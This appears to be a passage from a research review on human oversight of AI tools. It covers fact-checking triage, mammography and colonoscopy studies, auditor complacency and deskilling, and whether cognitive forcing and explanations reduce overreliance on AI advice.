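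In triage, a person usually decides the flagged cases and sees the tool's opinion. A tool could instead decide some cases itself and leave the rest to a person working without help. Agarwal and colleagues ran their fact-checking experiment, in which people made less effort when an AI was confident, mainly to find the best division of this kind.

In the experiment, an AI gives a probability *x* that a statement is true. *V*(*x*) is the probability that a person who sees *x*, and can then look for more evidence, classifies the statement correctly. An AI that decides alone calls the statement true if *x* is above one half and false if it is below, so it is right with probability

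max{*x*, 1 − *x*}.

The AI is right 90% of the time at *x* = 0.9, 80% of the time at *x* = 0.2, and 50% of the time at *x* = 0.5. A person who made perfect use of the AI's probability would do at least this well, because they could always copy the AI. If *V*(*x*) is lower than max{*x*, 1 − *x*}, the person is making the result worse, and the AI should decide. Otherwise, the person should decide.

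To estimate *V*, the researchers had 1,501 people in the United States each judge 30 statements based on Wikipedia. Participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, a leading model at the time (2024), and could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

People using the AI were right 73.5% of the time. The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, but people and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied it. Many had too much faith in their own research. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true.

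The researchers then tried five arrangements on 2,000 other people.

| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | The AI's probability | 74.9% |
| AI when it is confident, people otherwise | Only the share of their statements that is true | 74.7% |
| People always | The AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three probabilities, roughly low, middle or high | 72.5% |
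| People always | Only the share of all statements that is true | 68.9% |

The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability for each. It beat the AI alone by 1.6 percentage points, so people did improve the results. But showing them the AI's probability for the uncertain cases added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A probability near 50% gives people little information. The arrangement also cut the time people spent by 55%, because they never saw the cases that the AI decided.

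People's reduced effort was a small part of the reason for automating the cases on which the AI was confident. When people had to judge every statement, seeing the AI's probability cut their average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds and the share of statements for which they used outside sources from 69% to 63%. Time fell more when the AI was confident, by about 7 seconds for statements it rated more than 75% likely to be true. People also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI was sure were true than on those it rated at 50%, but this is partly because the statements on which the AI was confident seem to have been slightly easier for people too.

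The researchers estimate that the lost effort made people's own information only 0.1 points less accurate overall, but 2.7 points less accurate for statements that the AI rated as probably false. Correcting people's overconfidence would have raised their accuracy by 1.7 points. Overall, then, these fact-checkers lost much more accuracy by failing to weigh the AI's answer properly than by putting in less effort.

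Professionals have this problem too, but in a different form. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 180 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that was more accurate than almost two-thirds of them. On average, the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Confident predictions helped, but uncertain ones made the diagnoses worse, and the radiologists took more time when they had the AI. They gave its predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement is closer to one piece of evidence than two. Here too, the best arrangement gave most cases to either the AI or the radiologist alone.

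### A stronger model

*V* describes how people respond to a probability, so the researchers could estimate what would happen with a better AI without rerunning the experiment. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, with access to the web. It was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements, and the probabilities it gave were rarely close to 50%.

Under the best arrangement, the share of statements left to people fell from 45.5% with GPT-4o to 13.9% with Sol. The accuracy they added fell proportionally more, from 2.3 percentage points over GPT-4o alone to 0.4 points over Sol alone. If people had the final say on every statement, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than if Sol decided everything. On this task, a rule that a human must always decide would therefore have been slightly helpful with GPT-4o but harmful with Sol.

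Nobody in the experiment worked with Sol, and people might treat a model that is usually right differently from one that is often wrong. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If that sample is typical, Sol's true error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and people have even less to add.

This conclusion depends on counting all errors equally. About a third of the Wikipedia statements in the experiment were false, but misstatements in a set of accounts are rare. A program that declared all 10,000 transactions in the earlier example correct would be 99% accurate but useless. The researchers' method allows for other goals, so an audit firm could define *V* by the cost of errors instead of their number. If it costs $50 to check a transaction properly, checking the unflagged pile at random is worthwhile only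 if the average missed error costs more than $23,750 (475 × $50). Concealed fraud might cost that much, but a misdated invoice obviously wouldn't.

### If the probabilities are wrong

The method also assumes that the AI's probabilities are calibrated, so that, for example, 80% of the statements it rates as 80% likely to be true are true. Raw model scores often aren't calibrated. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o's scores by dividing them into 200 bands and calculating the share of true statements in each, which they could do because they had correct labels for almost 42,000 statements. They call calibration a fairly weak requirement because anyone with enough past cases and correct answers can do the same, and can repeat it as conditions slowly change.

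If the tool's confidence is poorly calibrated, the policy can fail badly in the cases that nobody checks. Suppose a tool settles 600 cases by itself with an average confidence of 95%, so the firm expects 30 mistakes. If a new type of contract has lowered the tool's accuracy on those cases to 80%, it makes 120. The policy still sends the uncertain cases to people, so their workload looks normal, and no reviewer sees the 90 extra mistakes. The cutoffs are also wrong, because they came from a *V* that the researchers measured with calibrated probabilities.

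Letting people decide the cases where the AI is confident would limit the damage only if they ignored its false confidence. Some would, since the fact-checkers gave the AI too little weight. Their overconfidence in their own judgment, which lowers accuracy when the AI is well calibrated, could protect them a little in these cases.

The researchers examined what happens if a designer deliberately exaggerates the AI's probabilities to make people follow it more. If people never noticed the exaggeration, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they learned to correct for it, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with unexaggerated probabilities. Accidental miscalibration could be worse, because people can learn to correct for a distortion only if they find out the right answers, as participants in the experiment did after every statement.

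A firm may learn which flagged transactions were wrong, but it rarely learns how many of the unflagged ones were, and a successful fraud looks like a correct transaction in its records. Recalibrating on past cases may not be enough either, as the behavior of managers in Bowlin's study shows. If managers move misstatements to wherever the tool is confident that nothing is wrong, its confidence becomes least reliable where the firm relies on it most.

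### Cancers that the software did not mark

Breast screening is a good place to study triage in practice, because cancers are rare and many of the missed ones are found later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one read each of the rest. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

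The radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% for the standard pair, without raising more false alarms. In the interim results, the AI had reduced the number of readings by 44%. So most of the images received less human attention, yet the system as a whole found more cancers.

The cancers that appeared between screenings are the best evidence on whether triage let more of them through.

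| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The groups were almost the same size. The rate of cancers found between screenings was 12% lower with AI. This difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the rate rose. Most of the improvement in the last row comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Some of these may have been slow-growing cancers that would not have caused trouble for years, if ever, so health could have improved less than detection did.

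An older experiment shows that marks can nevertheless mislead the person reading the image. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave readers mammograms that included many cancers the software of the day had failed to mark. Readers with the software's output recognized fewer of these cancers than a similar group without it. Because both groups read the same images, the difference suggests that the output made readers less vigilant.

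The two findings are compatible. Alberdi and colleagues deliberately chose many cases on which the software failed, while such cases were a small part of the total in the trial. The trial compared whole systems, so it can't show whether the Swedish radiologists also became worse at spotting unmarked cancers. If they did, the AI's own detections more than made up for it.

The trial's triage was also milder than showing people only flagged items, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. And nobody in the trial was trying to evade the software, whereas a dishonest manager can hide fraud where it is least likely to be flagged.

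## What repeated use does to attention and skill

Most experiments on assisted checking observe people for a single session, but auditors may use the same tool for years. If the tool keeps being right, they may monitor it less, which researchers call complacency. They may also lose interest in the work, or lose the skill they need to check the tool's output.

These changes look alike from the outside because they all leave more of the tool's errors in the file. A complacent auditor still knows how to check a lease and will probably do so after a scare. An unmotivated auditor may be careless even with work that didn't involve a tool. An auditor who has lost the skill can read the whole lease carefully and still miss a wrong end date. A firm could test for lost skill by taking the tool away for an afternoon and paying its auditors well for every error they find. If they find as many as they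 used to, the problem is their attention or motivation.

### A record that flatters the tool

In the classic work on complacency, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh reported in 1993 that people monitor automation less when it is reliable.

Some reduction in checking is sensible once a tool has a long record of correct work. Reading 20 leases correctly is weak evidence of reliability, because a tool that gets one lease in ten wrong still has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right (0.9²⁰). After 300 correct leases, an error rate above 1% is unlikely, and an auditor can reasonably spend the time elsewhere.

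But auditors count only the errors they notice. If the tool gets 10 leases in 100 wrong and the auditor catches five, it seems to be 95% accurate. If the auditor then relaxes and catches only two in the next hundred, it seems to be 98% accurate. That looks like a reason to relax further, even though the tool still gets 10 leases in 100 wrong.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this problem among people who use AI agents, which carry out a whole task from a short instruction. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One described checking at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Interviewees also described approving an agent's commands without examining them. Some knew they were doing it, and one called it a discipline problem. Others realized it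 only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist.

The researchers then watched 36 people use a coding agent for six short programming tasks, such as adding up a member's charges and refunds. Participants had to get each program through automatic checks before handing it in. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had an obvious defect that made it fail the checks, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch.

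Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable outcome (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they had fixed the defect.

Nearly all participants did some checking, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got. In the billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but a participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a nonzero balance instead of zero.

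| Where the checking stopped | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Participant did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example | 23 |
| Participant tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Participant recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Participant fixed the defect | 28 |

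More than half of the misses came from generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. A supervisor who knew only that the participant had run some tests would have been reassured.

Activity was a poor guide to how well participants checked. When they resolved a defect, they spent 62% of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43% when they missed it. They also took almost twice as long, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, though some of that time must have gone into the repair. Eye tracking and heart measurements didn't reliably distinguish resolved defects from missed ones. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness did a little better. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught.

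### Was it complacency?

Many of the misses may have had little to do with the agent's record. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The defects also varied in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the billing error, but only one of 12 fixed a scheduling program that merged two classes when one began the minute the other ended. Some participants didn't try very hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Nobody checked a colleague's code, so the study can't show that people are less careful with an agent's.

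The order of the tasks gives more direct evidence of complacency. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly makes people more careful and that a single success may undo this.

The 1 of 11 comes from only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If the alarm had simply worn off, the six should have fallen back to roughly 39%, the share of silent defects resolved by participants who had not yet met a visible failure in that round. That doesn't explain a fall to 9%. The six may have been weaker programmers, and harder tasks could also have contributed, although the difference remained after an adjustment for difficulty. The paper's combined rate of 40% for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14 successes,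 but the separate counts of 12 and 1 add up to 13. One more success among the six would double their rate.

Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had done. The share of silent defects resolved rose from 28% to 51%, while participants' confidence barely changed. About as many people did extra checks as before, but they targeted them better and understood the results better. Practice could account for some of the improvement.

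Two-thirds of the agent's programs were defective. People might miss a larger share of defects with a better agent, because the defects would be rarer. They might catch more when their own employer will run the code.

### Does AI make auditors care less?

Holmstrom and Peters predict that generative AI lowers auditors' motivation. They base this on self-determination theory, which holds that people are motivated when they feel in control of their work, good at it and connected to others. An auditor who receives finished analyses from an AI may have less say in the conclusion, learn less from doing the work and spend less time with colleagues.

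Holmstrom and Peters plan two experiments, with about 120 participants each. In one, junior auditors estimate losses on a bank's loans, by themselves or with a ChatGPT-like tool doing most of the task, and then answer questions about their motivation. In the other, more senior auditors do the same task and then judge a different bank's loan-loss reserve without AI. Before judging it, half of them rank reasons for finding their work rewarding in itself, while the rest rank something irrelevant. Holmstrom and Peters predict that auditors who used the AI will judge the second bank's reserve less well than those who didn't, and that the ranking exercise will reduce this gap.

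They do not appear to have published any results, so these predictions remain untested. Part of the reasoning has support. Holmstrom and Peters cite research by Kadous and Zhou in which auditors considered more of the relevant evidence when their interest in the work itself was prominent in their minds. It is less clear that a tool reduces that interest. Peters's earlier experiment found no sign that automation affected work the tool hadn't touched. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, the students who shared a task with a colleague were the ones who became less engaged.

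If the auditors who used AI do worse at judging the second bank, lack of practice could also be the reason, because the others will have just spent half the session analyzing loans by hand. Holmstrom and Peters plan to use different information for the two banks, but the two tasks require some of the same skills. The ranking exercise should help distinguish lack of practice from lost motivation, because it may restore motivation but can't supply the missed practice.

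With 30 auditors in each group, however, the experiment may be too small to tell. It would have the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of AI only if that effect were about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a short task. Even if the ranking exercise completely removed an effect of that size, a standard test would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

### An accounting firm that forgot a task

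*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed account of lost skill in accounting. It examines a Northern European accounting firm of nearly 1,000 people, called AccComp in the paper. The firm's accountants kept the records of client companies' buildings, machines and other long-lasting assets.

This work is harder than it sounds, because tax rules and accounting rules can spread the cost of an asset differently. Suppose a company buys a machine for €100,000. It might deduct €10,000 a year in its accounts for ten years, while the tax rules allow €25,000 in the first year. The accountant has to record the €15,000 difference and keep track of it for as long as the company has the machine. If nobody does this for several years, the source of the mismatch is hard to trace.

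In 2008, AccComp bought software that did all of this. Accountants entered the price and the method, and it produced reports in the format of the official tax form. It worked so well that questions from the tax office almost stopped. Sue, an experienced accountant, said "you didn't have to think about anything at all". The software could explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely asked it to. They submitted its reports without examining them, although they were legally responsible for the contents. When the tax office did have a question, another accountant copied and pasted the software's suggested answer.

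The firm had foreseen some of the danger, so it made one accountant responsible for attending outside training and passing the knowledge on. Attendance was optional for the others, and nobody tested what they knew. One of them recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already took care of the content.

In 2015, managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, clients and the tax office began asking about mismatches in the balance sheets. Nobody had recorded the differences between the tax and accounting figures, and some of the accountants hadn't known they needed to. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old software's vendor to trace the errors. It then made training compulsory, ran workshops and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017,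 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues attribute the decline to feedback loops. The software made the work easier, so accountants relied on it, became complacent and paid less attention. Their skills faded, which made the task harder to do by hand and the software more necessary. Similarly, the firm's results improved and it saw no errors, so it had no obvious reason to enforce the training.

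There are other explanations for much of what happened. Two of the accountants had joined the department at about the time the software arrived, so they may never have learned the difficult parts. The accountant responsible for training left soon after the replacement, taking much of the firm's remaining knowledge. Tax rules change every year, so even someone with a perfect memory of 2008 would have needed to catch up. Moving years of records to spreadsheets could cause errors at any firm. The best evidence of lost skill comes from Sue, who had known the work well and was no longer sure how to do it.

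The researchers relied on 25 interviews, mostly held after the event, and had no before-and-after tests of the accountants' skill. They had come to AccComp to study automation in general and changed their topic when they heard about the lost skills. The case therefore shows how skills can be lost, but not how often this happens.

The software seems to have made no serious mistakes in seven years. In a later article for general readers, Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still thought it highly beneficial and that complacency had caught the team off guard. The manager may be right that the software was worth buying. But if it had started making errors in its sixth year, the accountants would have had difficulty noticing them.

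### Technology dominance

The accounting researchers Arnold and Sutton had described this danger in 1998, in their theory of technology dominance. They argued that people rely more on a decision aid when the task is complex, when they know the aid well and when it suits their way of thinking. People with more expertise in the task rely on it less. In their account, heavy reliance leads to deskilling, because experts forget what they knew or beginners never learn it.

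Seethamraju and Hecimovic, in *AI Use in Auditing*, describe a 2023 extension of the theory that gives more weight to the tool's design and predicts the most harm from tools that hide their reasoning. They also cite research at a large audit firm where inexperienced auditors used software that tightly controlled how they worked. Because the software made the tasks so easy to complete, these auditors felt they had become better at auditing. If a firm asked its junior auditors whether a tool was harming their skills, they might therefore say it was improving them.

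Researchers have tested the theory's predictions about reliance more often than its prediction about deskilling. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found only a few empirical studies of how far reliance erodes skill. Deskilling is hard to test partly because auditors who do badly with a tool may be deferring to it rather than lacking the skill. To show deskilling, a researcher has to take the tool away and compare people who have used it for a long time with similar people who haven't.

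Audit firms mostly think they can manage the risk. Seethamraju and Hecimovic interviewed 14 people, nearly all of them partners, managers and technology specialists at audit firms. Interviewees said their firms limited AI tools to narrow tasks, generally made them optional and trained staff in new skills. One partner thought the skills for repetitive work could become obsolete without harm. But the same partner saw a dilemma. Auditors lose experience if AI takes on work that requires judgment, but they also need experience of the manual work that firms most want to automate.

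The researchers did not explicitly observe any loss of competence. This is only mildly reassuring, because AccComp's managers didn't notice a loss either until they removed the software. Several interviewees were also senior partners, who learned to audit before these tools existed and whose firms present the tools to clients as a benefit.

Beginners may be at greater risk. *Auditor judgment in the fourth industrial revolution* (Samiolo, Spence and Toh, 2024) drew on 44 interviews. According to Seethamraju and Hecimovic, the study found that automating simple tasks deprives new auditors of the chance to puzzle over evidence, experience they need to use AI well on harder tasks. A junior who has matched hundreds of invoices to shipping records knows what a normal invoice looks like. In *Navigating Professional Skepticism in the Age of AI*, the accounts of seven junior auditors in Sweden suggested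 that AI redirects their skepticism rather than replacing it, though automation bias was among their concerns.

Any such effect would take years to appear. The audit seniors in many experiments had about four years' experience, so a recruit who starts in 2026 and leaves the basic tests to AI will have that much experience in about 2030. Experiments on today's seniors are weak evidence of how well that recruit will review a file.

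### Doctors on the days without AI

A study of colonoscopy comes closer to the right comparison for studying deskilling, because it measured what experienced doctors found when working without AI, both before and after they had begun using it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen.

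Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used records from four Polish centers that introduced AI software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

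Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterward, on the days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by the science news service Scimex, called this the "first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling. Two of the study's authors told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior".

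The doctors' workload had also grown. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the centers used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The waiting-list patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons other than age and sex. The reason for the examination was unknown for over a third of patients.

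The results on the days with AI make a common cause like this more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of randomized trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points. If nothing else had changed, the rate on those days should have been around 36%. It was 25.3%, below the rate the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, though that difference could be due to chance. Different patients or rushed examinations would lower detection on both kinds of days. Deskilling could too, but only if the software failed to make up for the lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in those trials had become worse at working without it.

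The fall was also uneven. The rates after the introduction follow from the paper's totals for each center.

| Center | Without AI, before | Without AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

The two centers with the highest rates fell the most. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But regression alone should also have raised the rates at the low centers, and they didn't rise. The size of the overall drop depends heavily on Center 3. Without that center, the drop is from 24.7% to 20.2%, which chance could more easily explain.

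The harm to patients may have been smaller than the headline result suggests. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was nearly the same in both periods, and doctors found slightly more cancers in the second period (eight, compared with six). These numbers are small, but they don't suggest that doctors were missing the most serious growths.

Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. When considering whether the doctors might have changed over time for reasons other than AI, Budzyń and colleagues argue that people with so much experience are unlikely to change much in skill within a few months. That argument applies equally to a loss of skill caused by AI. Their own explanation is that people who rely on such systems become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without them. A doctor used to waiting for a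 marker on the screen may search the bowel less actively when no marker will appear, while still recognizing every adenoma that comes into view.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomized crossover trials. It would be cheaper to check detection rates at Polish centers that didn't introduce AI that winter. The suspension of screening affected those centers too, so a similar fall there would suggest that the patients or the workload were the cause.

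## Safeguards that change how a person reviews

AccComp's accountants could ask their software to explain its calculations, but they rarely did. A firm could try to break such a habit during review, for example by making people give their own answer before they see the tool's. Researchers have tested many such measures, and several make people accept fewer wrong answers. But a safeguard can do that by making people doubt every answer, so that they also reject more right ones.

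### Better judgment or more doubt

Saiewitz and colleagues ran an experiment on training with Hurtt's skepticism scale that separated the effect of telling people their scores from the effect of urging them to be more skeptical. Participants completed the scale and, a week later, examined two simulated cases in which a customer's reply to the auditors didn't match the client's records. The mismatch could mean that the client had invented a sale, or only that a payment was in the mail.

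Participants who received their scores took more skeptical actions, but their judgments were no more accurate. Participants urged to be more skeptical made more accurate judgments but didn't take more skeptical actions. The scores didn't predict how skeptically people behaved in the cases, so the feedback may also have misled some participants about themselves.

When a tool is usually right, extra doubt leads reviewers to challenge many more correct conclusions. Suppose that a tool reaches 1,000 conclusions, of which 100 are wrong, and that a reviewer challenges 20% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. If a safeguard raises both rates by 15 percentage points, the reviewer catches 15 more errors but also challenges 135 more correct conclusions, or nine for every extra error caught. If the tool were wrong only 1% of the time, the ratio would be 99 to one. A firm might accept these unnecessary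 challenges where a missed error could be a large fraud, but it would do better with a safeguard that made reviewers challenge more of the wrong conclusions without challenging more of the right ones.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before accepting an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. With an AI tool, it mainly targets commission errors, since someone who has already reached their own answer can compare it with the tool's.

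Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of it with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI gave advice, but it failed to recognize the right ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In the first design, people answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. In the second, they had to click to see the advice, and in the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. The three designs did about equally well, so the table combines them.

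| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | (does not apply) | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the damage from wrong advice, but it made no significant difference to accuracy across all questions. Given those averages, accuracy on the questions where the AI was right must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. That fall could be due to chance, but if it is real, forcing also led people to reject some good advice.

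Let *e* be the share of questions on which the AI is wrong. Forcing then changes overall accuracy, in percentage points, by about

19*e* − 5(1 − *e*) = 24*e* − 5.

Forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21% of the time. If its effects stayed the same with an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, forcing would lower accuracy by 3.8 points. Forcing would still be worthwhile in that case if accepting a wrong answer did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a right one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective designs only for the few cases where they would improve the decision most. By this estimate, those are the cases where the AI has at least a one in five chance of being wrong.

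Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Buçinca and colleagues report that most of the benefit went to people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. That holds for complete answers, which gave both the ingredient and its best substitute. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of complete answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait, and from 3% to 6% among the rest. But both groups became much better at finding the ingredient, improving from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Forcing therefore seems to help most people notice a mistake, but to help fewer of them correct it fully.

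### When the person and the AI make the same mistake

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested similar designs with a much better AI. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person, and the AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. When participants could request the AI's answer, they did so for about a quarter of the pairs, and overall they were no more accurate than when they always saw it.

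In another experiment, 86 people decided first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their minds. The table gives their final errors as a share of all decisions.

| | AI's answer shown at once | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Person was wrong and the AI was right | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Person and AI were both wrong | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| All errors | 7.7% | 6.8% |

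The difference in total errors could be due to chance. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more correct advice. In this experiment's totals, however, people who decided first rejected the AI's correct answers less often and shared its mistakes more often.

The reason is that they saw no advice when they agreed with the AI. In about 26% of the cases where the AI was wrong, they had made the same mistake on their own, so no disagreement appeared on the screen to prompt them to look again. An auditor and a program could likewise both overlook a lease amendment and agree on the wrong end date.

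People were fairly good at judging when to accept the AI's answer over their own. Calculations from the paper's figures show that when the AI contradicted them, they switched to its answer 59% of the time if it was right and 16% of the time if it was wrong. Some of this difference may come from people being surer of their answers on the easier pairs. There may also have been little overreliance to reduce. People who saw the AI's wrong answer immediately ended up agreeing with it 28% of the time, and people who got no advice gave that same answer 26% of the time.

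Other tests of forcing have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures failed especially among people low in need for cognition.

Reviewers of AI work also increasingly have to judge long documents, and they can't give their own answer first without writing the document themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried asking reviewers questions instead. They gave 214 people an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the resulting drafts, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their final assessment, some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some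 had to consider how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who considered changes accepted the most. But no group differed significantly from the control group, and the groups did not differ significantly in the mental effort they reported.

A statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants complicates this result. In the model's printed results, people who identified assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging a draft correctly. But those results also contradict the raw figures by reversing the order of all four groups and showing faulty drafts as easier to judge than sound ones. The most likely explanation is that the model estimates the odds of a wrong judgment, but they are reported as the odds of a right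 one. If so, identifying assumptions did help, even compared with no questions. Ghosh and colleagues would have to confirm this before a firm could rely on it.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

An explanation should help a reviewer most when it makes checking the answer easier than redoing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes the explanations they compared. Some people got turn-by-turn directions to the exit, which take about as much work to follow as the maze does to solve. Others got the AI's path drawn on the maze and could see at a glance whether it ran through a wall.

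The turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance. Explanations reduced it only when checking took less effort than solving the maze unaided. But the simplest explanation in these studies was unrealistically helpful, because the path changed color where it hit a wall. A program that could mark that spot would already have the information to reject its own answer.

When an auditor is checking a lease, a paragraph explaining how the software weighed the clauses is like the turn-by-turn directions. A link that opens the contract at the renewal clause is more like the drawn path. With the link, the auditor can read the clause in a few seconds instead of searching for it for several minutes, but it won't help the auditor find a lease that the software left out.

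Experiments with language models support this distinction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. Readers can check an answer against its sources, and they can find an inconsistency without consulting anything else.

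*Explanations Reduce Overreliance on AI for Easy Decisions* (2024) reports that explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. An explanation could save more work on a hard task, but it is often hard to check too, which may account for the result. A path drawn through a maze stays easy to check however large the maze is, but few explanations of a loan-loss estimate stay easy to check as the estimate gets harder.

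Explanations can also improve people's decisions without making them any better at spotting mistakes. In *The effects of explanations on automation bias* (2023), explanations didn't reduce the errors that come from relying too much on a tool, and sometimes increased them, but they saved time and often made people more accurate overall. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong, which is enough to raise accuracy when the AI is usually right.

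Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants the separate assessments that the AI had made from the car's photographs and from its specifications. People followed the AI more when the two assessments agreed, but their decisions didn't change when the assessments disagreed. By design, the AI was equally accurate either way, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Outside the experiment, agreement is often some evidence of accuracy, and participants may have reasonably assumed that it was here. But an audit firm that adds such a display to make people more careful could find that it mainly reassures them.

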